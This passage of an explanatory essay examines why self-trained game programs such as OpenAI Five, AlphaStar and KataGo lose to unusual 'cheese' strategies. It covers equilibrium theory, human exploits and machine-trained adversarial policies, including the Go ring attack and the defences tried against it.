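| Below 3.2% | Above 65% | Less scouting, fewer rushes |
| Below 3.2% | Below 65% | Less scouting, more rushes |

A program can get stuck in the last stage because rushes become more common only if some copy still tries one. Suppose a rush takes 15 decisions in the right order, and the copies make each of them only one time in ten. A complete rush would happen by chance once in 10^15 games, or about once in 1.3 million years at 2.1 million games a day. An incomplete rush is usually worse than normal play, so training would also discourage the first few steps. The program would keep playing without scouts until it met a person who rushed.

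Old versions can help if some of them used to rush. In OpenAI Five's scheme, old versions would have to rush in about 16% of their games to keep the overall share of games with a rush above 3.2%. At first, the program still scouts and easily beats the rushing versions, so their quality scores fall and the system draws them less often. Once the program stops scouting, they start to win. Their scores then stop falling while the others' continue to fall, so the system draws them more often again.

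Suppose the pool has 1,000 old versions, the ones that rush score 5 points below the rest, and the program beats the rest 60% of the time. The gap would close after about 830,000 games against the pool, or two days at OpenAI's rate. So the scheme can restore a forgotten defence fairly quickly, as long as the pool contains a version that used the attack.

### Misjudging who is ahead

A program with little experience of a situation may also fail to detect that it is losing. OpenAI Five had a value function, an output that predicts future reward. Training used it to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

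Suppose that in self-play games, the team with more kills nearly always has more buildings left too. The value function could learn to rely on kills and still be right in almost every training game. Human opponents might then give up kills while destroying buildings, and its estimate of the AI's position could stay high until the AI's base was about to fall.

This error would not directly cause OpenAI Five to make a bad move in a match, because it chose its actions without using the value function. But the same network produced both the actions and the value estimates, so whatever distorted one might also distort the other. A program that searches ahead, such as the Pokémon program PokaiTrainer, is more directly at risk because it compares moves by the estimated value of the positions they lead to.

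There is less evidence for this explanation than for the others. In the Arena, the program was slow to return and defend its base, which fits, but it could have estimated the danger correctly and still lacked a good response. The item Divine Rapier reduced the program's skill in a later training run, and Berner and colleagues suspect this happened because the item made rewards vary too much for the program to learn a reliable value function. If they are right, value estimates can be poor even in situations that training reaches.

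### What perfect play would guarantee

It would be easy to conclude that a sufficiently new strategy will always beat a program trained by self-play. In a two-player zero-sum game, however, there are strategies that no new idea can beat on average. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing their own. If σ* is an equilibrium strategy in a symmetric game, and u is the opponent's average score, then

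u(τ, σ*) ≤ 0 for every strategy τ.

No strategy can score more than zero against σ*, including strategies that nobody has thought of yet. If some new τ did, the opponent could gain by switching to it, and σ* would not be an equilibrium strategy.

In the scouting example, attackers at equilibrium rush in 3.2% of games and defenders scout in about 65%. Attackers then win 51.3% of games whether they rush or not. A defender who never scouts does just as well against these attackers, but would lose 90% of games to one who always rushed.

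The guarantee applies to average results, so an equilibrium player still loses individual games, sometimes to a rush. It may even respond poorly to a strange opening, as long as the opening doesn't improve the opponent's average result.

The guarantee also depends on how the game is defined. If the draft is part of the game, an equilibrium player won't lose on average to a lineup it has never seen, and it won't pick a weak lineup itself. If an audience gives it a weak lineup, perfect play guarantees only the best expected result that lineup allows, which may be poor. If the organisers add a new hero after training, the game is different and the old equilibrium's guarantee no longer applies.

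So a self-trained program is vulnerable where its play falls short of equilibrium. Trying an unusual strategy is one way to find such a weakness, but novelty alone doesn't make a strategy effective. The program could also have a serious weakness against a strategy it has met thousands of times.

### Why self-play may not reach equilibrium

Some forms of self-play do have convergence guarantees. In fictitious play, each new version learns a best response to the average of all earlier versions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reviews the classical result that this average approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) describes a similar result for no-regret learning, where each player eventually does almost as well as the best fixed strategy would have done.

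Both results are about the average strategy, which a program could play only by drawing one of its old versions at random before each game. The newest version can keep cycling between strategies even while the average converges. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* even calls the last version of a zero-sum self-play run "the worst object the run produced". OpenAI Five played people with a single recent version.

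*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) describes how simple policy gradient circles around the equilibrium, while newer methods damp the circling by pulling the policy towards a reference policy. If the reference is too old, the pull can also return the program to play that opponents can exploit.

OpenAI Five's training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), similarly limited the size of each policy update and included an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping actions random.

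Rudolph and colleagues compared PPO and two similar methods with four more specialised ones, most of which build on algorithms with guarantees. They used five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Across 7,000 training runs, none of the specialised methods outperformed the simple ones.

This is good evidence that ordinary self-play need not fail when players have hidden information. The researchers warn that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each specialised method, and that longer training might change the ranking.

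The simple methods still fell short of equilibrium. On a 3-by-3 Hex board, one of them reached an exploitability of about 0.20 after 10 million training steps, which means a perfect exploiter would win about 60% of games against it, leaving draws aside. The versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe in these tests have billions of possible states, but they are tiny compared with Dota 2, where nobody can calculate exploitability. An opponent's results there give only a minimum, which a better opponent might raise. If someone can beat a program in 80% of games, its exploitability is at least 0.6.

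The amount of randomness made a large difference. Rudolph and colleagues got the lowest average exploitability with entropy bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2, while the usual settings in popular software are between 0 and 0.01. Berner and colleagues at OpenAI found 0.01 best in early training and lowered the bonus later. The numbers aren't directly comparable because rewards differ between games. But Berner and colleagues chose the setting that gave the fastest progress against their reference agents, and a program can do well against those agents and still be easy to exploit.

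Randomness also makes learning noisier. An equilibrium policy often has to choose at random, so the same action can lead to different results depending on what the players do next. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, show that this noise remains even with a perfect value function. Their method averages over the possible next actions instead of using only the one that happened. In three games, it reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with other tuned methods and used about 5% more computation.

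There is still no general proof that PPO or Fan and Farina's method reaches equilibrium with a neural network. For two-player zero-sum games, Fan and Farina cite a proof that a policy-gradient method with a suitable pull gets close to equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. This is a strong theoretical result, but it is little practical help in large games, since even Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game, has at least 10^53 situations that a player can tell apart. Go programs have also lost to odd strategies, even though both players can see the whole board, so hidden information isn't the only obstacle.

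OpenAI Five also didn't train purely to win. Its reward included points for things like collecting resources, and an equilibrium for those rewards need not be one for winning. In a debugging accident, one of the developers replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros, and the new version won about 55% of games against the old one. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because it had little effect on the reward.

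### Teams of five

A Dota match is a two-player zero-sum game if each team acts like a single player controlling five heroes. OpenAI Five came fairly close to this because its five copies used the same parameters and saw nearly the same information, though each randomly sampled its own actions.

A team can do much worse when each hero randomizes separately. Suppose five heroes must all attack on the left or all on the right, and the enemy can defend only one side. If the team flips one coin for everyone, it attacks the undefended side half the time. If each hero flips a separate coin, all five choose the same side in only one game out of 16, and they all choose the undefended side in only one out of 32. This problem was probably smaller for OpenAI Five, because its heroes could see where their teammates were going and follow them.

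The guarantee for two players also requires all five heroes on a team to have the same goal. OpenAI's developers used a setting called team spirit, which ranged from 0, where each hero learned from its own rewards, to 1, where all five shared them equally. Below 1, a hero may gain by taking gold that a teammate needs more, so the guarantee no longer applies. Very early in training, the program learned fastest at 0, perhaps because it was easier to link each hero's actions to its rewards. The developers later raised the setting to 1.

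Even with shared rewards, a team can get stuck in a way that a single player can't. Fan and Farina define exploitability for any number of players as the average amount each could gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose a team always defends its base, and any hero who leaves alone dies, but all five would win if they left together. No hero can gain by changing alone, so by this measure there is nothing to exploit, even though the team is playing badly.

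Training may take a long time to find the better plan because several heroes have to try it at once. If each hero leaves the base in 1% of attempts, independently of the others, all five leave together once in ten billion attempts. Before the game starts, a human team can agree to try it.

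## How players find a cheese strategy and repeat it

Players who have beaten self-trained programs with odd tactics have mostly gone about it in the same way.

1. They try something unusual and watch how the program responds.
2. They notice a response that is wrong and that the program keeps giving.
3. They build a plan around that response.
4. They repeat the plan, in the same game or in later ones, because a frozen policy will respond the same way again.

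The first three steps also work against people. The fourth usually doesn't, because people catch on.

### OpenAI's one-against-one bot

In August 2017, a year before OpenAI Five's first public match, OpenAI brought a simpler program to The International. It played one-against-one Dota 2, in which a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. Both players used the same hero, Shadow Fiend, so the lineup can't explain any of the results.

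OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how Pajkatt, a professional player, beat the bot on the Monday of the event after buying a magic wand unusually early. The wand gains charges when a nearby enemy uses abilities, and its owner can spend them to recover health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight, healed himself with the wand and other items, and won. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against anyone with an early wand.

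More self-play alone couldn't have closed this gap, because the developers had given the bot a list of a few dozen item builds, or sets of purchases, and Pajkatt's wasn't on it. They added his build and continued training. On Thursday another professional, Sumail, noticed that the bot was using its razes, Shadow Fiend's bursts of damage, where its opponent couldn't see them. Abilities used out of sight don't charge a wand, which the developers hadn't known.

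Training also produced a baiting strategy. On Wednesday the newest version lost a lot of health at the start of each game, and the developers considered going back to an older one. Then they realised that the lost health was luring other copies into attacking too eagerly. With further self-play, the bot learned to counter this. So self-play can find both a cheese strategy and its counter by itself, provided that some copy tries the strategy.

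Pajkatt lost to the bot 2–1, two other professionals lost 3–0, and Arteezy lost 10–0, but all four thought Sumail would find a way to beat it. Sumail lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable, though he then won 2–1 against the previous day's version. If the two versions had been equally hard for him, the chance of both his wins coming in the last three of his nine games would have been 1 in 12. But he had also had six games of practice by then, so the extra day of training may not explain the difference.

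OpenAI also let visitors to the event try to beat the bot by any means. The visitors played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked.

- Pulling creeps. The player got the bot's creeps to chase him just as they appeared, and did this repeatedly until dozens were following him around the map. With no creeps to protect it, the bot's tower eventually fell.
- Buying speed. Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made the player much faster than the bot at the start of the game. He could kill it early and then needed only one more kill.
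- Landing early razes. A player who hit the bot with three to five razes in quick succession could kill it while both heroes were still at level 1.

Pulling creeps is the clearest cheese strategy of the three, because the player wins without outfighting the bot. It also works only after many repetitions, so a copy of the bot that tried it once or twice in training would have gained nothing. The speed items resemble Pajkatt's wand. The razes may just show that excellent players could sometimes win a straight fight. OpenAI says they took a lot of skill, and the players who managed them were rated 6,000 to 7,000, when 58% of players were below 3,000.

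Other ideas failed. SirActionSlacks, a well-known Dota personality, tried to distract the bot by rushing it with couriers, but the bot still won. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 1,000 games the visitors won.

The bot chose its actions about as often as a human does, according to OpenAI. But Greg Brockman confirmed to The Verge that it got information straight from the game's programming interface, which can supply data such as the distance between players. Exact distances help with razes, which hit at fixed ranges, but are little help against an opponent who runs around the map with a crowd of creeps following.

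OpenAI thought it could fix all three problems the way it had fixed the wand, by adding each missing situation to training. For the five-on-five game, it expected to need a program that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations" it had never seen.

### Crouching in Super Smash Bros. Melee

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes a program that trained for two weeks against old copies of itself. It always played Captain Falcon against another Captain Falcon, on the same stage. The researchers took it to two major tournaments, where it did well against every professional who was willing to play. Against the ten ranked players listed in the paper, it scored 65 knockouts and lost 36 lives.

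One player found that when he crouched at the edge of the stage, the program did not attack him and eventually fell off the other side. Crouching there is poor play against a person, who would walk over and hit the player. Firoiu and colleagues suggest that the program had never encountered anything like it, because it had only played old copies of itself.

The program's results against professionals depended partly on its fast reactions, which don't help against a player who just crouches. It could react in 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200. *At Human Speed* (2018), a later paper on the same game, notes that the fast pace pushes human players to the limits of their reaction time and that the 2017 program didn't have this handicap. Firoiu and colleagues found that they could train fairly strong programs with a delay of two or four frames, but performance dropped sharply at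 around six to ten. They add that Captain Falcon benefits less from fast reactions than many characters do, because his attacks take about a quarter of a second to start.

To make training more varied, the researchers then trained six networks against each other, each with a different character. These networks didn't show the strange behaviour, and the researchers used them as fixed opponents for later networks. None of the later networks found a similar trick, and the researchers tentatively declared the problem solved.

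This is better evidence than it may seem, because the same researchers had already seen a network find a trick against a fixed opponent. Networks trained with Q-learning against the game's built-in computer player consistently found a way to make it kill itself. The network moved to the edge of the stage and let the computer player start a two-part attack. The first hit landed, but the second missed and carried the attacker off the stage. Networks trained with another method, actor-critic, fought the computer player normally and never relied on this trick. The program that professionals played also used actor-critic. So when a network fails to find a trick, the reason may be its learning method more than its opponent. The paper also doesn't report that people tried to trick the six new networks as they had the first.

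The program had trained with one character on one stage, and Firoiu and colleagues write that it predictably did much worse if either changed. An opponent who could choose any character therefore wouldn't have needed to crouch to beat it. When they trained a single network to play several characters, it mostly used the few moves that were good for all of them.

### MaNa's drops on AlphaStar's base

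In December 2018 AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. Both sides played the Protoss faction, although TLO normally plays another. DeepMind announced these results in a live broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar in one more game.

The Escapist's opinion column *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* describes the game. AlphaStar had built a large army and sent it towards MaNa's base. MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base, where they started doing damage. They weren't a serious threat, but AlphaStar brought its whole army home. MaNa flew his units out as soon as the army arrived. When it left again, he brought them back, and the army turned around again. He repeated this until his own army was large enough to win.

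Players call this kind of attack a drop. It is a standard way to harass an opponent, but it was unusual for the same drop to keep working. The column lists several things a person would have tried: leaving a few units at home, building defences there, making one or two flying units to chase MaNa's away, or ignoring the drop and attacking his base. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Rick Korzekwa's article about the match wrote that a single Phoenix, which can shoot at flying units, would have dealt with MaNa's transport, but AlphaStar followed the transport with three Oracles, which can't.

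MaNa found and exploited this weakness within a single game. DeepMind had used a different version of AlphaStar for each of his earlier games, so anything he learned about one might not apply to the next. The program took its previous observations into account, but it still responded wrongly to the third and fourth drops.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers three explanations for the loss.

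- The new version had to move a camera around the map, as people do, while the earlier versions could see everything in view of their units at once.
- It had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the versions that beat MaNa.
- All the versions had flaws that were obvious to people, and MaNa happened to find one in his sixth game.

Korzekwa thinks the first two were probably the main causes. The new version seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, possibly because it couldn't look at both places at once. It had also trained only about as long as the versions that beat TLO, which had lost 94% of their training games against the versions that beat MaNa.

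The evidence about the camera is mixed. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that a version with a camera was almost as strong as one without, on an internal ranking based only on games against other versions of the program. In later tests, versions that had only learned to imitate people won 87% of games against the built-in computer player when they used a camera and 96% when they didn't. So the camera was a handicap, at least for those versions, but it doesn't explain why AlphaStar chased a flying transport with units that couldn't shoot at it.

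Korzekwa admits he can't rule out the third explanation. Nobody outside DeepMind knew whether any version had practised against drops like MaNa's. DeepMind reports that early versions often used risky attacks, such as quick cannon rushes, and that these were discarded during training. The versions had therefore faced some kinds of cheese, but defending against drops is a different problem.

MaNa may not have thought the drops decided the game. A poster in the TL.net thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) reports that he said so in a video. The news post that opened the thread credits his win to careful scouting and an overpowering army of Immortals, which are strong against the Stalkers that made up most of AlphaStar's army. These accounts are compatible with the column's, because even if MaNa won by having enough Immortals, he needed time to build them,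 and AlphaStar gave him that time by returning to its base.

### How much AlphaStar's speed contributed

Stalkers are ordinary early units that can teleport a short distance. Irpan (2019) explains that players normally counter them with Immortals. In one of the December games MaNa had Immortals, but AlphaStar attacked with several groups of Stalkers, pulled them back when they took damage, and gradually destroyed every Immortal. AlphaStar controlled its units so well that it made up for a poor choice of units.

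DeepMind said that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than MaNa's 390, and took 350 milliseconds to react. It concluded that the program had won through better decisions, not speed. But the average doesn't show how fast AlphaStar could act in short bursts. According to Irpan, it was limited to 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, or 50 actions. It could therefore take all 50 in two seconds, a rate of 1,500 per minute, as long as it did nothing for the next three. Viewers reported bursts of 900 and even 1,500 actions per minute.

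People also waste many actions. Korzekwa found that MaNa's fastest moments in one game came early, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, it reached nearly 500 actions per minute or more for at least five seconds of fighting. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found no clear case of a person exceeding 400 to 450 useful actions per minute in battle. He concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but warns that the comparison is harder than many critics thought.

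AlphaStar's speed also defeated one attempt to surprise it. Irpan describes a game in which MaNa built Dark Templars, invisible units that can destroy a base if its owner can't detect them. AlphaStar began building detectors the instant the Dark Templars came into range. A person has to spot a faint shimmer on the screen, whereas AlphaStar received a list that identified the Dark Templars, gave their positions and marked them as cloaked.

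OpenAI Five's fast reactions gave it a similar advantage. In its August 2018 match, one of the humans picked Axe, planning to teleport next to the program's heroes and force them to attack him. Irpan recalls that the program disabled Axe every time he came into range, before he could act. The plan was reasonable, but it would only have worked against an opponent that reacted a little more slowly.

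Fast, precise fighting may also make a program's strategy worse. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes an improved AlphaStar that could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, less than half the January limit, though the two may count actions differently. Versions trained with half the new limit were about as strong, but versions with twice the limit, or none, were weaker. The researchers suggest that the weaker versions may have spent their training perfecting their fighting instead of learning a variety of strategies. If that is right, the January version's skill with Stalkers may have left it less prepared for an opponent who avoided battles.

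### AlphaStar's anonymous games

From July 2019, players in Europe could opt in to playing AlphaStar on the ladder, StarCraft II's ordinary online ranking system. Its accounts didn't identify it, so opponents usually didn't know they were playing a program. Some realized afterwards and published recordings.

Korzekwa describes several mistakes in these games that skilled people almost never make. The program walled itself into its own base with buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous narrow passage to reach one well-placed enemy unit, and continued with a strategy that was clearly failing. Near the end of one game, when the Dutch player Lowko had almost won, he noticed that his opponent was using its workers to attack his base, which made little sense.

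These recordings are a biased sample, because players were more likely to recognise and share a game in which AlphaStar did something strange. Even so, Korzekwa estimates that the accounts that were probably AlphaStar's won 90 to 95% of their early games, before they reached the strongest opponents.

Vinyals and colleagues report that the final version played 30 games with each faction. It won 25 with Protoss and 18 each with Terran and Zerg, or 61 out of 90. The ranking system matches players of similar strength, so 29 losses are unsurprising and don't mean that anyone used a cheese strategy. Overall, the program was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

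Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's chance of winning depended on the difference in rating between it and its opponent in much the same way as a person's. If a simple trick for beating it had been widely known, it should have lost more games to weaker players than its rating implied. The finding is good evidence that the program had few weaknesses that opponents would hit by accident, but it is much less informative about weaknesses that somebody would have to look for.

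The researchers acknowledge that their test doesn't directly measure how well the program would withstand opponents who could exploit it over repeated games. An opponent who doesn't know he is playing a program has no reason to try odd actions, and someone who finds a weakness may never meet the program again. The researchers stopped an earlier round of tests after players had identified the account, and spread the final games over several accounts. So we can learn more about deliberate exploitation from MaNa's single game than from all 90 of these, although he played an older version with less training.

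### Nexto, a frozen program in public use

Nexto is a program that plays Rocket League, a game of football played with cars. Its developers, a group called RLGym, released it publicly. Cheaters began using it in ranked matches, where it beat very good players.

A cheater's copy of Nexto is a convenient target for a cheese strategy because it is the same program in every match. One of the developers, in a Q&A quoted by Kotaku, said a "silver lining" was the number of people now looking for behaviours to exploit, and hoped that someone would find an easy way to beat it consistently. Ted Xiao, an AI researcher, said in WIRED's *Cheaters Hacked an AI Bot and Beat the Rocket League Elite* that he had heard players were sharing such exploits. He suspected that the cheaters lacked the skill to retrain the program.

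Xiao was repeating what he had heard, and we can't tell from his remark what the exploits were or how often they worked. Some probably existed, but the Nexto case is much weaker evidence than the Melee case, where the program's own developers saw it fall off the stage.

### What looking for a trick costs

Most odd actions are bad moves, so a player who tries them will usually lose. Whether trying them is worthwhile depends on how many games the player gets. Suppose a player wins 10% of games with ordinary play against a program that doesn't change between games, and each new odd idea has a 2% chance of exposing a weakness. When an idea exposes one, the player wins that game and can win 90% of later games by repeating it. Otherwise, the player loses and tries another idea.

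Write F for 1 − 0.98^N, the chance of finding a trick within N games. The player spends F/0.02 games looking, on average, so the expected number of wins is

F + 0.9 × (N − F/0.02).

| Games against the program | Expected wins with ordinary play | Expected wins when looking for a trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 5 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 856 |

With these numbers, looking for a trick is a mistake in a best-of-five match but becomes worthwhile after about 11 games. This could explain why professionals did so badly against programs that other people later exploited. They had only a few games, and experimenting meant giving up a real chance of winning with their ordinary play. OG's N0tail may well have been right that his team needed about 50 games, although the chance of finding a trick could be far lower than 2% against a program as strong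 as OpenAI Five. The strong players who learned to beat the one-team Pokémon program also needed repeated games.

Players can also divide the search among themselves. If 100 people each try ten different ideas, and each idea has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. The other players can then copy the successful strategy, unless it takes unusual skill. OpenAI's visitors in 2017 could search this way, and so could the teams in its 2019 Arena, one of which won ten games in a row. Before the Arena, OpenAI wrote that it had known clever strategies could exploit its one-against-one bot, but didn't know how far this was true of OpenAI Five.

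Tencent's public test of its Honor of Kings program offered similar conditions, but the company's paper doesn't describe how people won their games. The winners may have repeated a trick or just played well.

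## Finding the weakness by machine: the attacks on Go programs

A person looking for a trick that beats a frozen program might play a few dozen games in a weekend, while another program can play a million. Go suits this kind of automated search because it has no draft and both players always see the whole board. If a self-trained Go program loses to a strange strategy, the cause can't be a lineup or hidden information, which leaves unfamiliar play as the cause.

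### Wrestlers, runners and goalkeepers

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) first developed the method on simulated sports. In *Adversarial Policies*, they attacked players that other researchers had trained by self-play to control robots in a physics simulator. In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. In another, a kicker takes penalties against a goalkeeper, and in a third, two sumo wrestlers compete to stay standing longer.

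The researchers froze one player, the victim, and trained an exploiter against it. Freezing the victim turns a game for two into a learning problem for one. If T gives the next situation from the current situation s and both players' actions, the exploiter faces

next situation = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s),

where a is the exploiter's action and π is the victim's policy. Because π never changes, the exploiter can treat the victim as part of its surroundings, like the floor, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

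The exploiter observed its own joints and the position of the victim's joints, the same kind of information the victim had. It had no access to the internals of the victim's network. It got a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing, with no reward for running, blocking or standing up. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores and used 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

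The exploiter that played the blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The exploiter won 86% of games, while the normal blocker won 47%.

Gleave and colleagues then blindfolded the runner by replacing its view of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blindfolded runner |
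|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Exploiter | 86% | about 1% |

Blindfolding the runner made it worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the exploiter. So the exploiter won by affecting what the runner saw, not by obstructing it.

Strange behavior alone wasn't enough either. Blockers that moved at random or stayed still won less than 1% of games, although goalkeepers that did the same won 30% to 50%. The attack had limits. In sumo, a wrestler who lies down loses, so the exploiter knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim usually fell over trying to tackle it, but against two others the exploiter did worse than normal opponents did. The attack also worked poorly with four-legged robots.

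When the researchers retrained the runner against the exploiter, the exploiter's win rate dropped to around 10%. They then trained a new exploiter against the retrained runner. The new exploiter won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

These victims were all worse than a person would be at the same sport, so they may have lost just because they were bad players. To rule that out, the researchers needed a victim much better than people.

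### An exploiter for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned from about 57 million games against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead, much as JueWuDraft's does in a draft. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that it plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

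The exploiter saw the board and could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers also let it run KataGo's network on any position, but not read the network's parameters. A normal search assumes that the opponent will reply well, so it rejects any trap that a good player would avoid. The exploiter's search took KataGo's replies from that network, so it could favor traps that KataGo was likely to fall into. The exploiter learned only from its own moves, and its goal was to win by any margin.

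The exploiter started against an early, weak version of KataGo without search, because it would have learned little from losing every game to a strong one. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. After it reached the newest network, the researchers kept increasing KataGo's search, from 2 visits to 131,072.

The first weakness the exploiter found was that KataGo passed too early. KataGo had trained under computer rules that count every stone still on the board at the end as alive. The exploiter took one corner and left stray stones across the rest of the board. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and KataGo passed without capturing them. The exploiter passed too, which ended the game, and most of KataGo's territory didn't count because enemy stones stood in it. This exploiter won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that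 played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

People might well pass in the same position, since human players agree afterwards which stones are dead. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on, with its options for human-style play switched off. However, 32 visits of search stopped the trick. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early and started again with a new exploiter.

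### The ring

The second exploiter found something much more serious, which the researchers call the cyclic attack. It goes as follows.

1. The exploiter places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The exploiter slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The exploiter fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which is usually enough to win.

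In a game that Wang and colleagues describe, the exploiter opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The exploiter's small group appeared at move 20, and the encirclement began at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Someone with a few months' experience of Go might have found the right move. The usual remedy is to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of space.

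KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed only shortly before the capture, often just one move before. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, adds that the estimate could stay high for many moves after the ring could no longer be saved. This is much better evidence of misjudged positions than anything in OpenAI Five's record, since its estimates during its odd losses are mostly unknown.

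The researchers also showed that the ring itself caused the errors. They took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break the ring without changing the best moves or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions completely differently.

The exploiter was terrible at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's rank. So KataGo beats every professional, the exploiter beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the exploiter. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top model allows for weaker players beating stronger ones in this way.

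This attack took a lot of computation in absolute terms. The exploiter needed about 2,200 days (six years) on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computation behind KataGo. It played only a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's number, but the later ones took a lot of computation because KataGo searched so much in them. An earlier version using 7.6% of KataGo's computation was already winning 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

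### How much search helps

| KataGo's visits per move | Exploiter's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Losing 97.3% of games means an exploitability of at least 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is real. Search does help, but it is a very slow fix, since ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

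To see why search helps so slowly, Wang and colleagues picked ten positions where KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But when the exploiter had trained against deeper search, the average distance from KataGo's fatal mistake to the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. The network still rates the ring as safe until the search gets close to the capture. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

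### Other programs, and Pelrine's wins by hand

Without further training, the exploiter won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than people. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. The exploiter's search was also still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponents.

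Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did far better. He studied the exploiter's games and then played the attack without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each playing with 100,000 visits.

He even won after giving the server's program nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would practically never lose to anyone.

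Pelrine's wins show that the weakness doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could work out. He had to build the ring, surround it and hold enough of the rest of the board in positions that differed from game to game. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt (Tencent's Go program) the same way.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. OpenAI's visitors in 2017 needed about a thousand games to find three tricks. In Go, it took a machine and a million games to find the attack, which a person could then copy.

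### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded quickly by starting some of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. These made up 0.08% of games from December 2022, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original exploiter won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter against the new KataGo for about half as long again. Still building rings, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

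Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences.

The first was an arms race in nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest exploiter, playing 18% of its games against that exploiter and the rest against itself. The exploiter then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won over 95% of games against every exploiter it had trained against, but the last exploiter, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Another exploiter, trained from an old version that had not yet learned to build rings, developed its own ring attack.

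The other defence was to replace the convolutional network used by KataGo and similar programs with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks build up their view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original exploiter won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, but after more training the exploiter won 78% against it at 65,536 visits.

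The table shows how often new ring attacks won against each program. It also gives the exploiter's total computation as a share of the defended program's.

| Program | Exploiter's computation | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
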